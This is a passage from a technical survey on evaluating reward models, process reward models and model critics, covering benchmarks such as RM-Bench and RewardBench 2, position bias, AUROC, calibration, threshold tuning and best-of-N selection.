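| Gemma 2 9B reward model, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

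Hard accuracy measures how often a verifier scores the correct response higher when length and formatting favour the incorrect one. The 2024 Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than random guessing on hard pairs. It ranked only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% of the hard code pairs correctly.

A verifier can also score well on hard pairs because it has the opposite bias, a preference for plainer responses. SOLAR probably had this bias, since it had the best hard accuracy among the 20 leading models in 2024 but did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones. A verifier with no stylistic preference would score about the same on easy, normal and hard pairs. Normal accuracy is a better guide than hard accuracy to how well a verifier detects errors, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects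 its judgements.

The two Gemma rows show why the columns need to be read together. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave more weight to training pairs that they expected to raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while the average barely changed. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which suggests that the retrained model was less influenced by style but no better at spotting errors. The researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the gain in hard accuracy may be smaller on other tests.

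Later models have largely closed the gap. The strongest reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on a much larger preference collection, ranks 93.5% of hard pairs correctly. RM-Bench is now of little use for distinguishing between the best reward models.

Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the results of models trained against four of the reward models. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with a sample of only 12 data points (four reward models on three kinds of task), so the evidence that RM-Bench is the better predictor is weak.

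### RewardBench 2: choosing one of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the pairs with sets of four responses, one good and three bad. The verifier gets credit only if it scores the good response highest, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and no earlier benchmark had used.

A verifier scores lower on four-way comparisons than on pairwise ones. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, a pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to a four-way accuracy of about 78%, and 80% corresponds to about 61%. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the change from pairwise to four-way comparisons could explain over half of that drop.

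The overall score is an unweighted average of six domains. The table includes the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led with an average of 84.1.

| Domain | Prompts | What the good response does | Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
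| Safety | 450 | Handles a risky request properly | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | 81.2 |

Progress since then looks modest. *Skill-RM* (2026), which has a general language model judge responses using task-specific instructions, reports a best result of 85.0.

The Ties domain tests whether a verifier gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven right answers, and all of them should also score above every wrong answer. Part of the domain score measures whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest measures whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose "red" scores 3.0,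 "green" 2.6 and "violet" 2.2, while the best wrong answer, "pink", scores 1.0. The gap of 1.2 exceeds the spread of 0.8, so the verifier passes both parts. If "red" scored 5.0, the spread would be 2.8 and the verifier would fail the second part. Training with such a verifier would push a model towards always answering "red". The gap and the spread are both differences between scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores does not affect them.

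Critics need a different tie rule because they often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point if the good response ties for the top rating with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. A critic that rates every response 5 therefore scores 25%, the chance level. They also asked each critic to pick the best of the four directly and reported whichever method gave the higher score, which favours critics slightly.

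### Does RewardBench 2 predict results in use?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 mostly predicts how well it selects answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

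The high figure is partly due to the setup. The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models were right so often that choosing among their answers made little difference. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises a correlation. Across the 17 reward models with detailed results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is about 0.92, but it falls to about 0.66 without three that the team had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark is therefore better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones.

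Training results were different. The team used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model being trained, called the policy, initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
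| Built on Tulu models, with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu models, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of only 49.8 raised the policy's score to 60.2. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference after training.

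Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to lineage. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, but different teams trained it further in different ways. Differences in training data can't explain the whole effect, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same preference data as most of the Tulu-based ones and still produced a policy that scored only 56.4. However, the finding rests on three reward models and one policy, and the experiments don't establish why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the published reward model directly.

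The older benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench correlate at 0.97, or at about 0.90 if the three models trained on reversed preferences are excluded. RewardBench 2 is harder, but it ranks these models in much the same order.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations: testing the measures themselves

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which measures best predict the result of training. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model stands in for human judges during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts.

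The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues computed seven measures on these votes. One is pairwise accuracy with tied votes excluded. Three use correlations to compare how the reward model and the voters rank the 20 models that wrote the answers. Two of these are the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, and the third is a correlation between tables of win rates. The remaining three measures concern how confidently the reward model separates those models.

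The second part contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt from one model. Its five measures are pairwise accuracy, AUROC, and three summaries of how good the reward model's highest-scored response is as the number of responses grows from 1 to 32.

To see which measures mattered, the team trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another from the same set, then trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models.

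Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome best, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. Each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so mistakes on single pairs average out. Such mistakes matter in training, where the reward model has to judge individual responses.

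The 66.6% is also better than it looks, because people disagree with each other, which limits how accurate any verifier can be. The highest accuracy on these votes was 68.6%, from an ensemble of critics.

On the checkable prompts, AUROC and pairwise accuracy predicted results better than the best-of-N summaries did. A reward model's scores in its worst categories also predicted results better than its average score. For accuracy on human votes, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when the team combined category scores by taking values near the minimum. The team suggests that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

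RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the outcome for these nine reward models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest, produced the lowest-ranked of the nine trained models, slightly below the untrained original. Three other reward models also failed to produce a model better than the original.

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, but they trained only nine models, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures and categories, so some high correlations could be due to chance. The accuracy measure had an advantage because Chatbot Arena users supplied both the test labels and the final votes. When the team adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations on human preferences fell slightly, while those on checkable answers did not change. The experiment used only one starting model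 and only DPO, so it does not show whether the same measures would predict the results of PPO.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Researchers have responded to these results partly by testing reward models on tasks closer to their intended use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a four-way benchmark covering ten cultures and trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on this benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores on cultural tasks, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench.

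*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlate with later results more strongly than those of two alternatives, but the rank correlation is only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. These figures are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, in which case even the higher one could easily be due to chance.

Besides pairwise accuracy, *RMGAP* (2026) reports how often a reward model puts the best response above all the alternatives, and whether its ranking stays the same when someone rewords the prompt. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) replaces fixed test pairs with contests between reward models.

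*R-Align* (2026) studies critics that explain their preferences. The critics' accuracy on preference labels correlated with the results of training at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. One explanation is that the critics' accuracies were nearly equal, between 73% and 76% on one of the three test sets, and such small differences predict little. The comparison also included critics that the team had trained to give sound reasons, so the stricter score needs testing on other teams' critics.

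### When a critic reads both responses together

A reward model normally scores each response in a pair separately, so their order can't affect the result. A critic is often given both responses in one prompt and picks the better one. Its choice may change when the responses swap places, an effect called position bias.

Current models often change their preference when the order of the two candidates is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four critics choose between summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the preference in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found an average error rate of 31.4% under swapping across eight critics, with none below 24%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate of inconsistent verdicts ranged from 25.3% for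 Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The direction of the bias depends on the critic. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second response in Claude-Haiku-4.5. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which compares recordings of speech, one model favoured the first recording and another favoured the second.

Position bias can ruin a benchmark that always puts the better response first. A critic that always picks the first response would then score 100%. With random order it scores 50%, but ordinary critics still get some credit by luck. Let c be the share of pairs that a critic gets right in both orders and f the share in which its choice flips. Each flipped pair is right in exactly one order, so:

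expected accuracy in random order = c + f/2

A critic with 80% accuracy and a flip rate of 24% is right in both orders on only 68% of pairs. If its flip rate is 53%, its accuracy can't exceed 73.5%, even if all its other verdicts are correct. *ParaPairAudioBench* reports the share of pairs that a critic judges correctly in both orders, and calls it consistent accuracy. A critic that guesses at random each time has a consistent accuracy of 25%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 50%.

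Consistency is harder to interpret when the critic can answer "equal", because a critic that always gives that answer is perfectly consistent but useless. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* therefore distinguishes full reversals from cases in which the critic calls the pair equal in only one order, and separately reports how often the critic picks the same winner in both orders.

Even without ties, consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had critics compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are for students to understand. Position bias occurred mostly when the two texts were similar in difficulty, and a critic's overall consistency did not predict how closely its final ranking matched the teachers'. Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking of many texts, but it matters when a critic must choose between two good answers.

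The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and combine the verdicts, which doubles the number of queries. Rating responses one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the options on the rating scale can still bias a critic's ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied that order and averaged the results. This clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, compared with asking the same number of times in one fixed order. The improvement was mainly for the critics with the strongest bias, and the other four tests were inconclusive.

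## What do thresholds, AUROC and calibration add?

A reward model or PRM outputs scores, which become verdicts only once someone picks a threshold, so its TPR and TNR describe it only at that threshold. AUROC and calibration use the scores themselves. AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, and calibration measures whether answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

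### From one threshold to a curve

Suppose a verifier scores six answers:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts the top four answers, for a TPR of 3/3 and a TNR of 2/3. At 0.75, it accepts only the top two, for a TPR of 2/3 and a TNR of 3/3. Youden's J is 0.67 at both thresholds, but the verifier accepts a wrong answer at the lower one and rejects a correct answer at the higher one.

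The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts nothing. As the threshold falls past these six answers' scores, the curve steps up by a third for each correct answer accepted and right by a third for each wrong one. The steps go up, up, right, up, right, right, and end at the top right, where the verifier accepts everything. Random scores produce a curve that follows the diagonal on average, and J is the curve's height above that diagonal.

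AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, counting ties as half. The example has 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs, and the verifier misorders one, scoring the correct answer 0.60 and the wrong one 0.70. Its AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate. For a verifier that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, it equals balanced accuracy.

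AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two verifiers with the same AUROC can have differently shaped ROC curves, and best-of-N with a large N depends mostly on the curve's slope near the origin.

Critics that give whole-number ratings produce coarse curves, because many answers share a rating. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report a tie rate of 27% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. To reduce ties, they average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the critic assigns to it. A critic that assigns 60% to a rating of 14 and 40% to 15 then gives 14.4 instead of 14. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic, averaging over 20 rating levels instead of taking the most likely one raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. If ties had earned half credit and the other pairs kept their order, the finer scores must have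 ordered about two-thirds of the tied pairs correctly, which means that rounding had discarded some useful information.

### Pairs from one problem or from many

Most test sets contain answers to many problems, and AUROC can differ greatly depending on which answers it compares. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with ten answers to an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten to a hard problem, one of them correct. A verifier ignores the content of the answers and scores every answer to the easy problem 1 and every answer to the hard one 0.

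Pooling the 20 answers gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 81 of them, the correct answer is to the easy problem and the wrong one is to the hard problem, so the verifier ranks them correctly. In another 18, both answers are to the same problem and their scores tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, which adds 9. In the last pair, the correct answer is to the hard problem and the wrong one is to the easy problem, so the verifier ranks them incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, while the AUROC within each problem is 0.50 because every pair ties. Both figures stay the same for any equal number of such easy and hard problems.

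Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem, and the within-problem term averages over those pairs. In the example, λ is 0.18 with two problems and 0.0018 with two hundred. If a test set has one answer per problem, λ is 0, and pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well the verifier separates correct from wrong answers to the same problem.

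Real scores show the same gap. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favours its most likely next token, predicts which of its answers are right. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, one such measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled figure came from different questions. Much of the gap came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Among questions with both right and wrong answers, certainty identified the easier of two questions 66.6% of the time and separated answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.615, a difference that could be due to chance.

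Bulut found that problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. He used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct. This method does not use the solution itself, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal state after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems, no better than chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for predictors of whether an agent will fail, with AUROCs of 0.732–0.752 pooled and 0.498–0.542 within tasks.

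These predictors use early or indirect signals, so a verifier that reads the whole answer should be better at separating correct from wrong answers to the same problem. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives some evidence of this. It reports a reward model's AUROC on groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92, so the model ranked most groups well and a few very badly.

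The right version of AUROC depends on the verifier's job. A filter that applies one threshold to every problem needs a high pooled AUROC, and it can legitimately treat a problem's easiness as evidence that an answer is correct. A verifier that chooses among answers to one problem needs a high within-problem AUROC. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) makes this argument for voting that weights each answer by its score, and averages AUROC over problems that have at least one correct and one wrong answer. The verifier described earlier, which scored an easy problem's answers 3 and 2 and a hard problem's −1 and −2, has a within-problem AUROC of 1 but a pooled AUROC of 0.75.

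Problem difficulty also affects the rates at a fixed operating point. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers in three domains and found that TPR rose as problems got easier, while TNR showed no consistent trend. A TPR measured on easy problems is therefore likely to overstate the TPR on hard ones.

### When the size of a score matters

AUROC uses only the order of a verifier's scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.7 are correct.

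Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average score − share correct|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

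Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a verifier gives 50 answers a score of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 50 answers a score of 0.3, of which 15 are correct. The table compares this verifier with a stretched version, which changes 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.3 to 0.80, and with a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.6.

| Verifier | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Answers accepted at 0.5 |
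|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.150 | 50 |
| Stretched (0.99 and 0.80) | 0.81 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 100 |
| Constant (0.6) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 100 |

Stretching the scores keeps their order, so AUROC doesn't change, but calibration becomes much worse. Verdicts at a fixed threshold of 0.5 also change, and TNR falls from 0.875 to 0. The constant verifier has a perfect ECE because it scores every answer 0.6 and 60% of the answers are correct, but it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. ECE should therefore never appear alone. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate correct from incorrect answers, but it also depends on the base rate. A constant verifier that always outputs the base rate would score 0.24 here and 0.09 on a set that is 90% correct.

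Calibration matters when someone acts on the score itself, but not when the verifier only picks the highest-scored answer, because stretching the scores wouldn't change the choice. If a system abstains below 0.8, at least 80% of the answers it gives should be right. With the stretched verifier, it would give all 100 answers and only 60% would be right. A rule that stops generating once an answer reaches 0.9 also depends on the score matching the chance that the answer is right. When scores are used directly as rewards in training, the gap between them determines how strongly the model learns to prefer one answer over another. The original verifier separates its two groups by 0.6 and the stretched one by only 0.19. This matters for SWE-RM, a reward model for software agents.

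Developers can often correct poor calibration by using labelled answers to fit a rising curve from each score to the share of answers that are correct. The curve may become inaccurate if the problems get harder, because a smaller share of the high-scoring answers will then be correct.

The word "calibrated" doesn't always refer to this property. Kwok and colleagues say that finer ratings make a critic's scores better calibrated, but their evidence is pairwise accuracy and a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is the average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect attempts, divided by the gap's standard deviation. Both measure how well the critic separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, and neither would change if every score were doubled.

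### Thresholds tuned on the benchmark

Published TPRs and F1 scores for PRMs depend on how the researchers chose the threshold. *FreePRM* (2025) varied the threshold for one PRM on ProcessBench. As the threshold rose, the PRM accepted fewer correct solutions. Its accuracy on faulty solutions rose at first, then fell sharply as it began to flag correct steps that came before the real errors. Balanced F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.9, so the common default of 0.5 would have understated what this PRM could do.

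Tuning the threshold avoids that problem but creates another if the researchers tune on test items. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model to predict its final score at every token, so that a drop in the score can reveal a faulty step. He tried different ways of turning scores into step verdicts for this model and several competing models. Following Zheng and colleagues, he kept the method and threshold that gave each model its best F1 on GSM8K, which also counted for a quarter of the final average.

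| Model | GSM8K (used for tuning) | Average of all four subsets | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov's model | 68.9 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| ImplicitPRM-DPO | 72.1 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| ImplicitPRM-DPO, reference-free version | 57.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |

Nikulkov's model has the best average among the models trained only on outcome labels, but the reference-free version of ImplicitPRM is slightly ahead when the tuning subset is excluded.

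Other studies set thresholds differently, which makes their numbers hard to combine. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers keep their own step verdicts, while those with unbounded scores get the threshold that works best on the MATH subset. This gives the second group an advantage on MATH, but Jia and colleagues' own PRM is in the first group and doesn't benefit. Sun and colleagues choose each PRM's threshold on a separate development set for each domain. This keeps test items out of the choice, but a user would need labelled examples from every domain to do the same. Reporting AUROC alongside F1 would help show whether a low F1 comes from the PRM's scores or only from its threshold.

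### Making a critic stricter or more lenient

A critic that writes its verdict in words has no score to threshold, but it still has a tendency to accept or reject, which prompts can shift. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* compares a basic prompt with one that tells the small model Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the stricter prompt raised the share of errors located from 14.5% to 18.0% but cut the share of correct solutions accepted from 84.2% to 58.4%. Balanced F1 rose from 24.7% to 27.5%, although the average of the two rates fell by 11 points.

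The same study found a way to adjust strictness inside the model. A critic usually writes one paragraph about each step, and the team suspected that the model's internal state already favoured a verdict at the blank line before that paragraph. They had the critic judge faulty solutions 16 times each and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They averaged the internal state at the relevant blank line over the rejections and over the acceptances, then subtracted the acceptance average from the rejection average. Adding this difference to the model's state during later judgements makes the critic stricter. A similar vector made from correct solutions makes it more lenient.

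In tests on Qwen3-8B, the strict vector reduced the number of faulty solutions accepted by up to 33.3%, and the lenient vector reduced the number of correct solutions rejected by up to 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each vector reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, much as moving a threshold does.

The team's full method, VerifySteer, tries to improve both rates. A small network first predicts whether the solution is correct, and the method then steers the critic towards strictness or leniency accordingly. On ProcessBench this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced F1 from 69.9% to 72.3%. A majority vote over four answers scored about the same (72.2%) but took four times as much computation. On Hard2Verify, VerifySteer raised the TPR of FARE-20B, a critic trained for verification, from 76.2% to 81.0%, and the share of first errors it located from 28.5% to 37.3%. The gain in locating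 errors is the stronger evidence, because Hard2Verify has only 42 correct solutions and the TPR gain amounts to two of them. The small network is itself a verifier, so some of the improvement may come from its predictions rather than from better control of the critic.

Majority voting, by contrast, made Qwen3-8B in thinking mode more lenient without making it much better at finding errors. On Hard2Verify, a vote over eight answers raised its TPR from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of errors it located rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

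### AUROC, calibration and best-of-64 side by side

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report ranking, calibration and usefulness for the same verifiers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and several verifiers scored them. The Probe is a small network that reads the writing model's internal state at the end of an answer. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The multi-sequence verifier, MSV-64, reads the internal states of all 64 answers together, and MSV-1 has the same design but reads one answer at a time.

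The table gives results on Omni-MATH, where a randomly chosen answer is right 24.3% of the time. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the verifier gave to the true outcome. Like the Brier score, it penalises both poor separation and poor calibration.

| Verifier | AUROC | Log loss | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSV-1 | 0.871 | 0.488 | 31.8% |
| Probe | 0.884 | 0.439 | 33.4% |
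| PRM | 0.883 | 0.501 | 33.9% |
| MSV-64 | 0.929 | 0.371 | 35.4% |

The Probe and the PRM have almost the same AUROC and choose answers about equally well, but the Probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.12 compared with 0.22 for the PRM. A system that abstains when confidence falls below a threshold would therefore do better with the Probe, while one that only picks the best answer could use either.

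MSV-64 is best on all three measures in the table. Kim and colleagues attribute its better choices to better calibration, but their other results don't fit that explanation well. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, MSV-1 had a slightly better Brier score than the Probe (0.082 against 0.086) and the same AUROC to two decimal places (0.95), but its best-of-64 accuracy was lower (46.2% against 49.0%). Best-of-N depends on how answers are ranked within each problem, while Kim and colleagues' AUROC pools answers from all problems. MSV-64 can also use the agreement among the 64 answers as a clue to a problem's difficulty. Part of its higher AUROC may therefore come from separating easy problems from hard ones, and calculating AUROC within each problem would show how much.

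The highest of many scores also tends to be an overestimate. On MATH, the Brier score of the Probe's chosen answers was 27% worse when each was chosen from 64 candidates rather than 4, even though more of the chosen answers were right. MSV's Brier score barely changed. Anyone who reports a confidence with the chosen answer should measure calibration on chosen answers, not on all answers.

Kim and colleagues also tested early stopping. The writing model produces 64 solutions in parallel and gives a provisional answer each time it writes "Wait". The system stops generation as soon as any answer's score reaches a threshold and returns that answer. On MATH, a version of MSV-64 built for this task matched the best accuracy of the single-answer verifiers with less than half the tokens.

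The team presents this as a benefit of calibration too, but they compared the verifiers across all thresholds. Stretching a verifier's scores would only move each result to a different threshold, leaving the curve of accuracy against tokens unchanged. The comparison therefore tests whether scores are in the right order across problems and across stages of a solution. A developer needs calibration when they have no labelled problems for tuning the threshold and must trust that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success.

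## Which measures predict how well a verifier chooses among answers?

Best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which the verifier picks a correct answer from N candidates, is the most direct test of how well a verifier chooses. Lightman and colleagues graded their verifiers this way in 2023, and it then became the usual measure for PRMs.

### Reading a best-of-N score

A best-of-N score means little without two reference points. A random pick is right as often as the model that wrote the answers, and a perfect pick is right whenever at least one of the N answers is right. The share of problems with at least one right answer is the model's pass@N, or coverage. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a random pick from eight answers is right 20% of the time and a perfect pick 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time. A verifier whose picks are right 52% of the time achieves about half of the possible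 improvement over a random pick.

Over a whole test, coverage is lower than this calculation suggests because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

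Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a third useful comparison because it needs no verifier. Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers on 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time. The outcome verifier's picks were right 63.8% of the time, only slightly better than majority voting at 61.3%.

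A best-of-N score also depends on the model that wrote the answers. If all N answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every verifier gets the same result. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write eight answers to each problem in seven tests. On GSM8K, majority voting scored 96.7% and a perfect verifier would have scored 98.1%. The 12 reward models compared scored between 95.4% and 97.9%, so the test barely separated them. On the harder OlympiadBench, where a perfect verifier would have scored 59.6%, they ranged from 38.2% to 49.9%.

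How well a PRM chooses among answers also depends on how researchers combine its step scores. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on automatic labels, which estimate whether a step leads to a right answer, chose better when only the last step's score counted. PRMs trained on judgements of each step's correctness did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores. A comparison that combines scores the same way for every PRM can therefore favour one kind of training.

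### Right answers with wrong steps

Best-of-N can penalise a process verifier for judging steps correctly. Suppose one solution to the egg problem reaches the correct answer, 7, through two mistakes that cancel out, while another makes one mistake and ends in 8. Both contain an error, so a process verifier that scores only the steps has no basis for ranking the first higher. Best-of-N counts only the first as a correct choice, so it favours a verifier that scores solutions by their final answer despite faulty steps.

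Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Balanced F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| A language model's judgements of the same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |
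| Automatic, from the Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |

The two measures rank the first three PRMs in opposite orders, but the fourth is the worst on both. All four have lower best-of-8 accuracy than majority voting, which scored 66.2%, and the differences among them are small. About two-thirds of the one-point gap between the first PRM and the third comes from a single test, Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9% and 37.1%. If that test had 272 problems, which is consistent with those percentages, the gap is 13 problems. The results are therefore weak evidence that the two measures conflict, but they show that PRMs with similar best-of-8 accuracy can differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

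Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right final answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in about 33% of these solutions, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B in about 14%. The team's final PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version, located it in about 56% and 66%. The team trained these two on automatic labels, keeping only solutions where a language model agreed with the label about where the error was.

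Some PRMs seem to judge mostly the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they examined gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and the lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's score when that score is the product or minimum of the step scores. They attribute this pattern to developers optimising PRMs for best-of-N.

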